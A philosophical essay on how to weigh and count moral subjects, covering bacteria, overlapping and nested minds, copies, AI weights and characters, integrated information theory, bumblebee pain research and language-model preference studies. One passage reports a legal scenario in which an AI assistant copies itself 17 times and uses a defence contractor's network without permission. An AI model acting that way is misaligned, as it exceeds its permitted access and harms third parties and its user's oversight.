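Birch's threshold is qualitative. He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for us to identify what might harm the system and design precautions. For candidates, we have to consider which precautions would be proportionate to the risk. The second condition is practical, since there's little point in a duty to protect something if nobody knows how. But Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that some animals that fall short may be just as sentient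 as the candidates but less studied, in which case they miss out because scientists haven't studied them enough.

Birch thinks we should err on the side of caution because we tend to do sentient beings terrible harm when we treat them as if they felt nothing, whereas treating things without feelings as sentient often does much less harm. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that caution alone doesn't favour either side. Until we know more, a cautious person who mainly wants to avoid hurting fish would restrict fishing, while one who mainly wants to avoid harming people who live by fishing, or restricting their freedom, would allow it. They also imagine a runaway trolley that will hit either your neighbour or a colony of ten million ants, where it isn't obvious which choice is the cautious one.

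Birch can answer that he only asks for *proportionate* precautions, and he wants panels of citizens to decide what is proportionate. Letting your neighbour die would hardly be proportionate. Precaution gives us a reason not to ignore the ants, but to judge what is proportionate we also need to know roughly how much an ant matters compared with a person.

### 10^30 bacteria

Weights can be very small and still lead to surprising conclusions. There are about 10^30 bacteria on Earth. If each has a weight of 10^−20, so that a hundred billion billion of them matter as much as one human, their total weight is

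10^30 × 10^−20 = 10^10

There are about 8 billion humans, so at a weight of 1 each, all of humanity has a lower total than the bacteria.

In the Reducing Suffering essay *Bacteria, Plants, and Graded Sentience*, Tomasik starts from a much higher weight. He puts the chance that bacteria are sentient at 10^−8 or more, and the chance that he would then weigh them about equally with large animals, to within a factor of 100, at 10^−2 or more. To be conservative, he lowers the combined weight to 10^−12. With 5 × 10^30 bacteria, this is still equivalent to 5 × 10^18 humans. Insects give a similar result with less extreme assumptions. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong use a figure of 10^19 insects, so if each has a millionth of a human's capacity for good and bad experiences, together they are equivalent to 10^13 humans.

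The most obvious reply is that nobody knows whether the moral weight of a bacterium is 10^−20. At 10^−25, all the bacteria together would matter as much as 100,000 people, and at 10^−35 they would matter less than one person. We can't distinguish between these weights by intuition. That is a good reason to distrust the total, but it doesn't mean the total is small.

If the 10^−20 is a probability, bacteria almost certainly don't matter at all, and anyone who ignores negligible probabilities can ignore them. If it's a degree, the bacteria certainly have a total weight of 10^10, and only requiring a minimum degree of sentience or agency would exclude them. Reducing Suffering considers whether some component of consciousness works as an on/off switch for moral consideration, but doubts that we will find a single simple trait that does this.

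Some versions of the argument also contain a mistake known as the two-envelopes problem. Suppose there is a chance of 10^−20 that a bacterium matters as much as a human, and that otherwise it matters 10^−30 times as much. Measured in human units, the average weight of a bacterium is about 10^−20, so the roughly 10^30 bacteria on Earth are together worth 10^10 humans. Measured in bacterium units, a human is worth 1 bacterium with a probability of 10^−20 and 10^30 bacteria otherwise, which averages to about 10^30, so all the bacteria on Earth are together worth one human. The same probabilities give answers that differ by a factor of ten billion because the first calculation holds the value of a human fixed and the second holds the value of a bacterium fixed.

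We could defend the human unit because human experience is the only kind we know at first hand. Reducing Suffering also notes that the wager can still work if sentience is all or nothing, because a bacterium might then be worth exactly zero, and we can't use something that might be worth zero as a unit. But the essay rejects this picture of sentience and recommends giving bacteria a tiny weight directly, as a judgement about how much to care. In its view, animals would probably still dominate. This avoids the two-envelopes problem, but only by choosing a weight low enough to avoid the wager's conclusion.

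Everyday decisions depend on how much difference we can make, not on the total. If a course of antibiotics killed 10^13 bacteria, their combined weight would be 10^13 × 10^−20, or a ten-millionth of a human, which is negligible compared with curing the patient. Killing bacteria may also just leave more food for other bacteria. The weight could matter for decisions that affect whole ecosystems, and Reducing Suffering suggests that growing crops may increase the number of bacteria while reducing the number of animals. But we would still need to know whether a bacterium's life is good or bad for it, and we have hardly any evidence about that.

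Finally, we could refuse to add up the good of different individuals. Many philosophers reject utilitarianism because it ignores what John Rawls called "the distinction between persons". Godfrey-Smith describes views that consider each individual's good separately. On such a view, a person with an infection has a strong claim and each bacterium has at most a negligible one, however many there are. But these views need some other way to settle conflicts between large groups, and Harsanyi and Oesterheld can't adopt them because their theories rely on sums.

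## Counting subjects that overlap, nest or can be copied

A theory that adds up welfare over physical objects has to count every object it admits. We can usually count bacteria, except those that are dividing, and so multiply 10^30 of them by a weight. But the objects a theory admits can also overlap, contain one another or come in identical copies, which makes them harder to count.

### One cloud or a million

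The philosopher Peter Unger raised the basic difficulty in 1980, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* explains it with a cloud. The cloud seems to have an edge when seen from the ground, but up close the droplets gradually get sparser. Take the core of the cloud plus any selection of the outlying droplets, and you have something that looks and behaves like a cloud. Twenty outlying droplets give 2^20 such collections, or just over a million. If one of them is a cloud, the others seem to qualify equally, so there are either more than a million clouds or none.

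Unger answered that there are no clouds, and his reasoning applies to most ordinary things, including people. Others accept that there are a million clouds, or say it is a brute fact which droplets make up an object. David Lewis thought that in everyday speech we count things that are almost identical as one. That is good enough for a weather report, but to add up welfare we also have to deal with things that overlap by a half or a tenth. Lewis saw a related difficulty in the case of Fred, who has one house even if it's unclear whether the garage is part of it. But the house with the garage is not almost identical to the house without it.

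Builes and Hare, in *Why Aren't I Part of a Whale?*, apply the puzzle to conscious beings, as Unger had done in *The Mental Problems of the Many*. They pick one of Barack Obama's skin cells, Skinno, and call the rest of him BarackMinus. If Obama lost Skinno, he would still be conscious and would be exactly as BarackMinus is now. So if a thing's consciousness depends only on what the thing is like in itself, BarackMinus is already conscious. The same argument applies to Obama minus almost any other small part.

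Each extra particle doubles the number of parts a body has. One of the two philosophers is about 20 kilos heavier than the other, or roughly 2 × 10^27 atoms, so he has at least 2^(2 × 10^27) times as many parts. Not all of these parts would be conscious, but he would still have vastly more conscious parts than the lighter man. If we counted them all, curing his headache would matter more than anything we could do for the lighter man.

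Builes and Hare also give an argument that these extra subjects don't exist. Suppose you wake up in one of two prisons, and think it equally likely that the prisoners are evenly divided or that 99% of them are in the West Prison. If you then learn that you are in the East Prison, your confidence that 99% are in the West Prison should fall from 50% to about 2%. In the same way, if nearly all conscious beings on Earth were parts of the largest whale, it would be very surprising to find yourself part of a human, so finding that you are is evidence against the extra subjects.

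Neither of them accepts this argument in the end. The lighter one denies that learning who you are should change your view of what the world is like. The heavier one thinks that all the conscious parts of a body are aware of exactly the same things, so you can't sensibly ask which of them you are. If he is right that these overlapping beings share one awareness, it is doubtful that a million of them give us a million times as much to care about morally.

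### How often does Oesterheld's sum count one agent?

Oesterheld adds up welfare over every finite set of cells, and relies on meaningless sets being indifferent to everything. This may deal with sets that contain only debris, but not with sets that contain an agent plus debris. He doesn't calculate how much difference these make, though it is a short calculation.

Take the earlier example of a set of cells that can hold 1,000 structures, ten of which serve a goal u. The probability that one of those ten has the goal was 0.96. Now add a cell that makes no difference to u. There are 2,000 possible structures, and 20 of them serve u equally well. The likelihood of each under u falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and under indifference from 0.001 to 0.0005. Both have halved, so the probability of u is

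0.2 × 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.0005) = 0.01 / 0.0104 ≈ 0.96

The larger set therefore enters the sum as a further structure with the same goal and the same welfare, and so does every other set we can make by adding irrelevant cells. In a window of 25 cells, an agent of five cells leaves 20 others, each of which we can include or leave out:

- The sum counts the five-cell agent 2^20 = 1,048,576 times.
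- It counts a ten-cell agent 2^15 = 32,768 times.

The smaller agent counts 32 times as much as the larger one, whatever the size of the window, because 2^(n−5) / 2^(n−10) = 2^5. Each extra cell an agent needs halves its share of the total, so an agent that needs five cells counts about 3 × 10^299 times as much as one that needs 1,000.

This favours agents that need few cells, whereas Builes and Hare's count favours heavy people. This is because they count only the parts of a body, while Oesterheld's sets can also include what surrounds it. A cell that an agent can do without is therefore treated like a cell of empty space nearby, since the sets with it and the sets without it both count. If two agents each need ten cells and one of them also carries ten spare ones, the sum counts both equally often.

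The calculation uses only two hypotheses, u and indifference, but Oesterheld's list also includes goals about the added cells. If those cells are all blank, the agent might want u and also want them to stay blank. Twenty blank cells raise the likelihood of this compound goal by a factor of 2^20, but if the extra wish takes 40 bits to describe, as it did for the blank patch, the compound goal is still a million times less probable than u alone. In a blank window of several hundred cells, the compound goal would be more probable than u alone, and the padding would add a satisfied preference to the sum.

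### Why the order of addition matters

The grid in the Game of Life is infinite, so any agent's cells are contained in infinitely many finite sets of cells. If the extra cells in a set don't change its welfare, and each set is counted separately, one contented agent at a single step produces infinite total welfare.

Infinite sums are awkward even without this overcounting. The series

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

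adds up to about 0.69. If we take two positive terms before each negative one,

1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + …

we still use every term exactly once, but the total is about 1.04. The positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms alone to minus infinity, so the result depends on how fast we draw on each. As Oesterheld notes, a theorem of Bernhard Riemann's says that we can rearrange a series of this kind to reach any total we like. If the terms are the welfare of contented and frustrated agents scattered over the grid, we need an order in which to add them. Time supplies an order for the steps, but nothing in the grid determines which of the sets at a single step comes first.

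Oesterheld suggests comparing two histories term by term. We subtract each set's welfare in the second history from its welfare in the first, and the first is better if the differences add up to more than zero. If two endless worlds differ only in a single term, which is 3 higher in the first, then the first world is better by 3, although both totals are infinite.

But the overcounting returns in most moral choices, because they involve trade-offs. Suppose one history is better by 1 for an agent of five cells, and the other is better by 1 for an agent of ten. Infinitely many sets contain each agent, and we can ignore the sets that contain both. If we go through ever larger windows, the small agent's sets outnumber the large agent's by 32 to 1, and the sum of the differences grows without limit in the small agent's favour. If we instead take 100 of the large agent's sets for each one of the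 small agent's, the sum grows without limit in the large agent's favour. Both orders include every set exactly once. Oesterheld's comparison can't settle such a choice until someone fixes the overcounting.

The sum also counts an agent once for every step it exists. If two agents want the same thing and get it, but one lasts for 100 steps and the other for ten, the first contributes ten times as much welfare. Tomasik thinks this is roughly right, and that a preference someone has held for a billion years should count for more than one held for a millisecond. He admits that it might then matter more to help the old than the young. On the grid, counting this way gives more weight to the block, which never changes, than to anything that has to struggle to survive.

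### Minds inside minds

Even if we could ignore the padding, we would still have to deal with large systems whose parts are also subjects. Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, discusses a thought experiment in which the people of China telephone one another in a pattern that copies the workings of a brain. If the right pattern is enough for a mind, the calls create a collective mind. The citizens stay conscious while they make their calls, so there would be at least two layers of minds.

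If we count China's collective mind in addition to its citizens, we also have to decide whether China minus one unimportant citizen is another mind with its own moral weight. Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Tomasik asks whether this would also be true of each state, city and household, and whether a merger between two companies reduces the number of conscious beings. He thinks these questions are silly and arise only because we try to divide the world into separate minds. He may be right, but a utilitarian who adds up the welfare of individuals has to divide the world into individuals somehow.

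Groups are easier to assess as agents than as conscious beings. Suppose three directors must decide whether to build a factory, and each thinks they should build it only if there is enough demand and the site is safe.

| | Enough demand? | Safe site? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

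If the company votes on the two questions separately and acts on the answers, it will build the factory even though two of its three directors oppose it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and Christian List and Philip Pettit have used it to argue that a group can be an agent in its own right, with attitudes that we can't simply infer from its members' attitudes.

If each director's preference counts as 1, one director for building and two against give a total of 1 − 2 = −1. Counting the company as a fourth subject that wants to build raises the total to 0, or to +1 if the company has twice the weight of a director. So whether we count the company can decide what we ought to do. Tomasik finds it slightly odd that a company could count in its own right as well as through the people in it. He doesn't currently care about companies separately, but he is more inclined to care about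 alien agents that aren't conscious. He suspects this is because he can more easily imagine being the alien, which is a weak reason for treating them differently.

Choosing a level matters less when the whole's preference is the sum of its parts' preferences. Tomasik compares a decision to an election among neurons, in which 55% favour staying awake to answer a message and 45% favour sleep. We can count the separate votes, which leave a net 10% for staying awake, or count the person's single preference at a strength of 10%. Both give the same answer, as long as we don't add them together. With the company, the level matters because its decision isn't the net result of what its directors want.

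A single animal may also contain several subjects. *When Counting Conscious Subjects* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2025) asks whether an octopus, whose arms work partly independently of its head, is one conscious subject or nine. *Counting subjects* (Gottlieb and Fischer, 2024) examines the usual assumption that each animal contains only one. Rethink Priorities' *Do brains contain many conscious subsystems* considers whether parts of a person's brain have experiences the person never learns of. It concludes that many groups of neurons are very unlikely to stand in the right relations to one another, even if their activity seems as complex as a whole brain's, and it advises against acting on the idea for now.

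### Copies

A brain and its exact duplicate raise a counting problem even though they share no parts. Bostrom (2006) argues in *Quantity of experience* that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than one. If they had only one, copying a brain in severe pain wouldn't add any pain, and destroying one of two happy copies wouldn't remove any happiness.

Oesterheld's sum also counts copies separately, because each set of cells has its own term, whatever state the other sets are in. For example, it counts each glider that a glider gun fires.

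*Quantity of experience* also argues that the number of identical experiences can be fractional when a computation runs on unreliable parts or with varying degrees of parallelism. Suppose a computer carries out every step twice, on two sets of circuits. If the two sets never affect each other, they are two computers. If we gradually merge the circuits until they share every part, we end up with one computer, but it is hard to say which connection reduced the number from two to one.

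If copies count separately, a preference can gain weight by multiplying. niplav imagines a preference that as many instances of itself exist as possible. Suppose one agent has it and 1,000 agents with equally strong preferences want the opposite. If the agent and its copies double in number ten times, there are 1,024 of them, and a utilitarian who counts everyone equally should now help them keep multiplying. We could prevent this by counting only the preferences that exist at a chosen date, but then we would also ignore everyone born after it.

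### Weights, running copies and characters

These questions are already practical for AI systems, because companies can load a language model's weights onto many computers at once. Suppose a company runs one set of weights on 20 computer clusters and uses it for two characters, a patient tutor and a brisk travel agent, across a total of 1,000 simultaneous conversations.

| What we count as one subject | Number of subjects |
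|---|---|
| A set of weights | 1 |
| A character | 2 |
| A copy running on a cluster | 20 |
| A conversation | 1,000 |

If the company closes the travel agent's 400 conversations and retires the character, it has ended no subjects on the first count, one on the second, none on the third and 400 on the last.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, discuss a legal version of the problem. In their opening story, somebody lets an AI assistant try to speed up their home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other systems, and the home network ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. Was the assistant one agent or 18? They want the law to tie every action to a responsible human, and also to identify units with stable, coherent goals, because a penalty deters only if it falls on something whose goals it frustrates.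 They argue that we can't rely on a model, a running instance or a thread to be such a unit, because copies may share a goal or work against each other.

One proposed solution is a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AI systems, that can hold property and pay damages. Its proponents expect the systems in charge to share control only with others that have the same goals, since sharing it with the wrong system could leave them without the money and computing power they need. Over time, each company should come to behave like one coherent agent.

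Grouping systems by their goals makes sense for deterrence, since it hardly matters which of two systems we penalise if both care about the same bank balance. But it is a poor way to count moral subjects, because two doctors who want only to save the same patient are still two people. Arbel and colleagues say their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

If the conversation is the subject, it can be hard to locate in the hardware. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors of a GPU cluster?*, points out that clusters of graphics processors, the chips that run large language models, often interweave the computations for many responses. Even if one of these computations would produce a mind when run by itself, it isn't clear what to say when it is mixed in with the others. A fixed part of a chip may work on one response now and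 another a moment later, so a boundary drawn around the hardware won't pick out either response. The glider raises a similar problem, because it leaves any fixed block of cells after a few steps.

A character is even less tied to hardware. The tutor's 600 simultaneous conversations differ in what has happened in them, and often in what the tutor is trying to do. If Bostrom is right that even two identical brains have separate experiences, and if these conversations involve experience at all, it would be strange to count the tutor as one subject present in all 600.

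### Keeping only one of the overlapping systems

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory limits the number of conscious subjects using a quantity called Φ (phi). Φ measures how much a system's parts, working together, determine about the system's own past and future states beyond what they would determine separately. To find Φ, we divide the system in two in the way that makes the least difference, and measure what is lost. If a system consists of two parts that don't affect each other, separating them loses nothing, so its Φ is 0. The theory therefore doesn't count an agent and an unconnected cell together as a conscious subject.

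Under the theory's exclusion postulate, when candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. So BarackMinus isn't conscious if Obama's brain, or some part of it, has a higher Φ, and a nation made of conscious citizens can't itself be conscious.

The rule always gives a whole number of subjects, but a tiny physical change can alter that number. Suppose two people's brains each have a Φ of 10, and surgeons join them one nerve fibre at a time. As long as the combined system has a Φ below 10, there are two subjects. When one more fibre takes it above 10, there is one. If both people were in the same pain, that fibre may have halved the amount of pain. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find such sharp cutoffs implausible. The essay *Mind is uncountable* notes that the theory's creators openly accept them.

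The postulate also makes a person's consciousness depend on what she is connected to. If telephone calls in China produced a system with a higher Φ than any citizen's brain, every citizen in it would become unconscious, even if they went on talking as before. A defender can reply that telephone calls are much too slow and sparse for this to happen, but the theory still implies that it would happen if the connections were fast and dense enough.

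We can't apply the rule to Oesterheld's formula just by keeping the set with the highest probability of having a goal, because in the 25-cell window the five-cell agent and all its padded versions tie at 0.96. One of Tomasik's suggestions is to look for the smallest system that does what a certain kind of experience requires, which would exclude his example of a person plus some air in front of her forehead. Applied to goals, this would break the tie by keeping the five cells and dropping the other 1,048,575 sets. But when a system has redundant parts, as brains do in great number, there may be no single smallest system. If any nine of an agent's ten cells are enough for its goal, there are ten smallest sets, each lacking a different cell, and we would count the agent ten times.

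### Counting what is shared only once

Another remedy is to count experiences instead of the subjects who have them. Two cases from Schwitzgebel and Nelson show how this would work. In Tiny Overlap, two alien brains have a million experiences each that the other lacks, and they share one, the faint sound of a distant motor. In Massive Overlap, they share a million experiences, but one also sees a green dot and the other a red dot. If every experience is worth 1, the totals are:

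| | Counting by subject | Counting by experience |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Overlap | 2,000,002 | 2,000,001 |
| Massive Overlap | 2,000,002 | 1,000,002 |

Most people would say that Tiny Overlap involves two aliens and Massive Overlap hardly more than one, and the right-hand column fits this. Counting this way would also prevent Obama from counting for more because of BarackMinus, since the two share nearly everything.

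Counting a shared experience once is less attractive when the experience is important. If two people share one hand and somebody hits it with a hammer, counting the pain once seems unfair to them. One answer is that a sensation is good or bad mainly because of its place in the rest of a person's mental life. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins joined at the head, seem to share some sensations, but only Krista likes ketchup. If they really share a single taste, that taste can't be very good or bad in itself. Krista's enjoyment and Tatiana's disgust are separate, so we can count both. Similarly, two people who share a hand may share the sensation of the blow but each have their own fear, distress and spoiled plans.

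To count preferences, we would need to know when two sets of cells share one preference and when they have two that are alike. Doubrovinski's test for copies may help. If we change the five cells of an agent, the agent changes in every padded set at once, so there is one preference. If we change one of two distant gliders, the other stays the same, so there are two. The difficult cases are in between, such as a company and its directors, who can change their minds without changing the company's decision.

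### Leaving the number indeterminate

Schwitzgebel and Nelson think there may be no exact number of subjects. They define a conscious subject narrowly, as a bundle of experiences that someone has together, such as the taste of cake and the warmth of tea. They borrow a thought experiment from Luke Roelofs in which two brains are joined, one neural connection at a time, until there is a single subject. The number of subjects either stayed the same throughout, jumped at one particular connection, or changed gradually. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think a jump would be very surprising, since even the freezing of water looks less sudden when examined closely.

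One of their examples is an AI system in orbit that controls 200 robots on a planet, each with its own processor. If the parts are closely connected, there is plausibly one subject. If the parts exchange only occasional messages, there may be 201. For many arrangements in between, they think the number is indeterminate, and that saying there are 101 subjects would wrongly suggest something like 101 ordinary people.

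The usual objection is that we can't imagine being somewhere between one subject and two. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that asking us to imagine this is contradictory, because it asks for the *one* thing it is like to have experiences that don't fully belong together. That seems a good answer, but it only removes an objection. The positive argument for in-between cases is that sudden jumps are implausible, and someone who accepts integrated information theory already accepts such jumps.

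If they are right, some sums of welfare have no exact value, but we can still make many comparisons. Suppose a plan would give the orbiting system 5 units of welfare per subject, for a total of between 5 and 1,005. Giving the system 6 units per subject would be better however many subjects there are. Giving 5 units each to 300 people would also be better, because the total would be 1,500. But if the alternative is to give 5 units each to 50 people, for a total of 250, neither plan is definitely better, and they aren't exactly equally good either. Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities assumes that we can rank any two outcomes, so a utilitarian who accepts indeterminate numbers of subjects would have to give up that assumption.

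## What the tests say of a bacterium, a bumblebee, a human and a language model

Imagined cases like joined brains and orbiting robots are useful because we can adjust them, but a theory of moral subjects also has to cover real things. We can ask the same four questions about any of them. Does it have a clear boundary? Does a goal predict its behaviour better than a rule does? Does it adapt when its actions start to have different effects? Is there evidence that it feels anything?

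### Does a bacterium seek food?

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and swims by rotating several filaments. When their motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forwards in a "run". When some motors turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell "tumbles", ending up pointing in a roughly random direction. In 1972, Howard Berg and Douglas Brown followed single cells with a tracking microscope and found that runs lasted about a second on average and tumbles about a tenth of a second.

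The cell gets closer to food by swimming straight for longer when conditions are improving, because it can't steer. Receptors on its surface control an enzyme that activates a small protein, which makes the motors turn clockwise and the cell tumble. When an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate binds to the receptors, the enzyme slows down and the cell tumbles less often.

Other enzymes then slowly attach small chemical tags to the receptors, which restores the first enzyme's usual activity. Because the number of tags lags behind the current concentration, it acts as a short memory. In effect, the cell compares the last second or so with the three seconds before it. If the concentration stops rising, the cell soon tumbles at its normal rate again, however much aspartate there is.

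A plain rule for when a bacterium tumbles predicts its movement better than the assumption that it seeks food. Suppose that in each tenth of a second, a cell tumbles with a probability of 7% if the food concentration is rising and 10% if it is falling. Runs towards the food then last 1.4 seconds on average and runs away from it last 1 second, so the cell drifts towards the food. A food-seeker that knew it was going the wrong way would tumble at once, but in any tenth of a second this cell has a 90% chance of swimming on. It makes the food-seeker's best move only about 59% of the time. Even if we give the food-seeker the error rate that best fits the data, ten seconds of swimming favour the plain rule by about 10^17 to 1.

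The cell's receptors are noisy, so it can't tell straight away that it is going the wrong way, and tumbling at once would often be a mistake. A goal-based model that included the cell's real limits would predict its behaviour much better. But to build that model we would have to describe the receptors, the noise and the memory, which would mean writing down most of the rule. The goal is more useful over several minutes, because it lets us predict fairly well that the cell will end up near the aspartate without using any chemistry.

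Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't digest and ignores some that it can, so its goal isn't exactly food, either. A cell keeps following an indigestible attractant even though it gains nothing, so it doesn't adapt to what its swimming achieves. Natural selection could produce cells with a different rule, but that would be the lineage adapting rather than the individual, as with the moth and the hot lamp.

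The bacterium does best on the boundary question. It builds and repairs its own membrane, and the edge is unclear only while the cell divides. There is hardly any evidence that it feels anything. It has no neurons, and most of the behavioural signs that researchers look for in animals don't apply to it. One that does is weighing good against bad. Adler and Wung-Wai Tso reported in 1974 that *E. coli* exposed to an attractant and a repellent together responds to whichever is present at the more effective concentration. Such weighing can therefore require no more than two kinds of receptor that feed into one enzyme.

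### A bumblebee between sugar and heat

So it matters how an animal weighs good against bad. Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, tested 41 foragers from eight colonies, one at a time, in an arena with four feeders. (Nociception is the detection of harmful stimuli, which can happen without pain.) Two feeders always held a 40% sugar solution. The other two held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. One colour marked the first pair and another the second, and the experimenters swapped the colours between bees.

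Each bee first made five to ten trips from the nest with all the feeders at room temperature. After a 45-minute break, she started again with the good feeders heated to 55 °C. When all four feeders held 40% sugar, heating two of them cut their share of the feeding from 50% to 30%. The less sugar the unheated feeders held, the more often the bees fed at the heated ones.

The statistical test of this trade-off gave p = 0.039 with 32 bees, so if heat and sugar didn't interact, about one such experiment in 26 would still produce a pattern at least this strong. Every bee also went through the unheated stage first, so she was more experienced, and perhaps more tired, by the heated stage. This order can't easily explain why the groups differed, but the experiment is worth replicating.

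On average, the bees landed on feeders without feeding 2.45 times during their first trip and 1.09 times during their last. Gibbons and colleagues infer that the bees had learned to use colour or position to choose a feeder before they could taste the sugar or sense the heat. If so, the trade-off relies on memories in the brain, whereas a bacterium only combines signals present at the time. The researchers describe the result as consistent with a capacity for pain, but not as formal proof of it.

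The goal "she wants strong sugar and avoids heat" predicts this behaviour well, because it fits every group and both colour schemes, while a rule such as "go to pink" fits only half the bees. A rule for learning colours would also work, but it would have to specify which results make a colour attractive, and that comes close to stating the goal. In a simple model where the probability of choosing a feeder is proportional to e^reward, heat lowered a feeder's reward by ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. This number measures how much the bees would give up to avoid the heat, not how much it hurt, if it hurt at all.

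It is less clear whether this goal belongs to the bee or to her colony. A forager carries nectar home, so "collect sugar" describes the colony's goal just as well as hers. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* (2017) mentions that a honeybee attacked at a food source will stop other bees from advertising it. Still, the heat burns only the individual bee, so she is the natural candidate for questions about pain.

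Bees also adapt. When experimenters heated a feeder, the bees changed their choices within the same experiment. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, a 2023 review, reports that honeybees and cockroaches learn to avoid places where they received electric shocks. Fruit flies avoided an odour after a single pairing with shocks. Some insects get faster at switching when experimenters repeatedly reverse which signal predicts which outcome.

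The evidence for feeling is mixed. In the 2017 honeybee study, injured bees could choose between plain sugar water and sugar water with morphine, and they showed no greater preference for the morphine than uninjured bees did. The paper also noted that nobody had yet reported prolonged grooming of an injury. Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024) narrowed that gap in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*. They touched one of each bee's antennae with a hot probe, and over the next two minutes the bees groomed that antenna more than the other.

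Simpler explanations remain possible. Bumblebees that have just had an unexpected sip of sugar are more willing to approach an ambiguous signal, which some researchers compare to optimism. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* (2017) replies that the sugar may just increase their appetite. We could also describe the heat experiment as a contest between two drives. But that description also fits a hungry person who reaches into a hot oven, so it isn't evidence against pain. Because one result can be explained in several ways, we need several kinds of evidence, and for bees there are now a few.

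### A person without a single utility function

Sentience is easiest to establish in humans, because each of us knows our own experience directly, and other people have similar brains and tell us about theirs. People are also good at adapting, often after only reading a note. If preference utilitarianism worked smoothly for anyone, we would expect it to work for people.

In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group could let 400 die for certain or take a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and only 22% chose the certain option. Both groups had the same choice, described differently. If the groups were alike, at least half the people would have chosen differently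 had they read the other description. Oesterheld's utility functions assign numbers to histories of the world, so describing a history differently can't change its value.

People can also contradict themselves about a single pair of options. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) studied pairs of bets like these, leaving out some small losses:

- Bet A gives a 35-in-36 chance of $4.
- Bet B gives an 11-in-36 chance of $16.

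Given two options, A and B, many people choose A but put a higher price on B. Suppose Ann would pay $5 for B and sell A for $3.50. We sell her B for $5, let her exchange it for A, which she prefers, and buy A back for $3.50. She agreed to every step, but she ends up $1.50 poorer, with neither A nor B. To satisfy her preferences, we would have to decide whether her choice or her prices reflect them better.

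Evidence from her brain might settle this. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between juices. Some neurons fired more when the monkey placed a higher value on the juice offered, whichever juice it was, which suggests that the brain represents value on a common scale.

The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv disputed this reading in 2021, in *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (or Anywhere Else in the Brain)*. They argue that brains may not, by default, store values on a common scale and use them to choose. Neurons whose activity rises with value might instead reflect something that usually accompanies it, such as attention. An animal can also learn to choose well without stored values, by becoming more likely to repeat whichever action was just rewarded. It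 may end up choosing the better juice 80% of the time, and we could fit a utility function to its choices, even though nothing in its brain corresponds to that function.

The dispute is still open. If Hayden and Niv are right, a utility function summarizes someone's choices and can't be discovered by looking inside the person. Oesterheld could accept this, because he never assumed that a true goal existed inside the structure. But we would lose one possible way to choose between the possible goals in his account, or between Ann's choice and her prices.

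People have preferences even though they lack a complete and consistent ranking of all possible histories. Ann wants not to be burned, however we describe the burning, and on a preference view this is enough to make burning her wrong. An ethics that required such a ranking would exclude humans, the clearest moral subjects we have.

Even in people, sophisticated behaviour can occur without experience. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they aren't aware of seeing. Kagan and colleagues suggest that this processing may belong in Class II, where the rule is fixed, and note that these patients report no sense of agency over the responses.

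### Do language models have coherent preferences?

We can ask a language model what it prefers thousands of times without tiring it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented the options in both orders, because models often favour a position. They then fitted a model in which every outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

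P(x over y) = Φ[ (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ]

Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability. If x is 1 higher than y on average and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. Some of the values are disturbing. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o made choices that implied trading about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

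In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that inconsistent choices are more than noise around one ranking. If a model's choices came from a single ranking with independent noise, a model that preferred A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time would have to prefer A to C at least 70% of the time. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. In nearly every case, the choices broke this condition far more than such noise would produce, even with the wording and order held fixed.

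Their alternative is that a model has several consistent rankings and uses one of them for each answer. Suppose a model uses each of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time. It will prefer A to B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B to C and C to A, although no single ranking contains a cycle. Explaining GPT-OSS 20B's answers to the moral dilemmas took the equivalent of 3.9 rankings. Gemma 4 31B's answers to the dilemmas took only one, but its answers about jokes took three.

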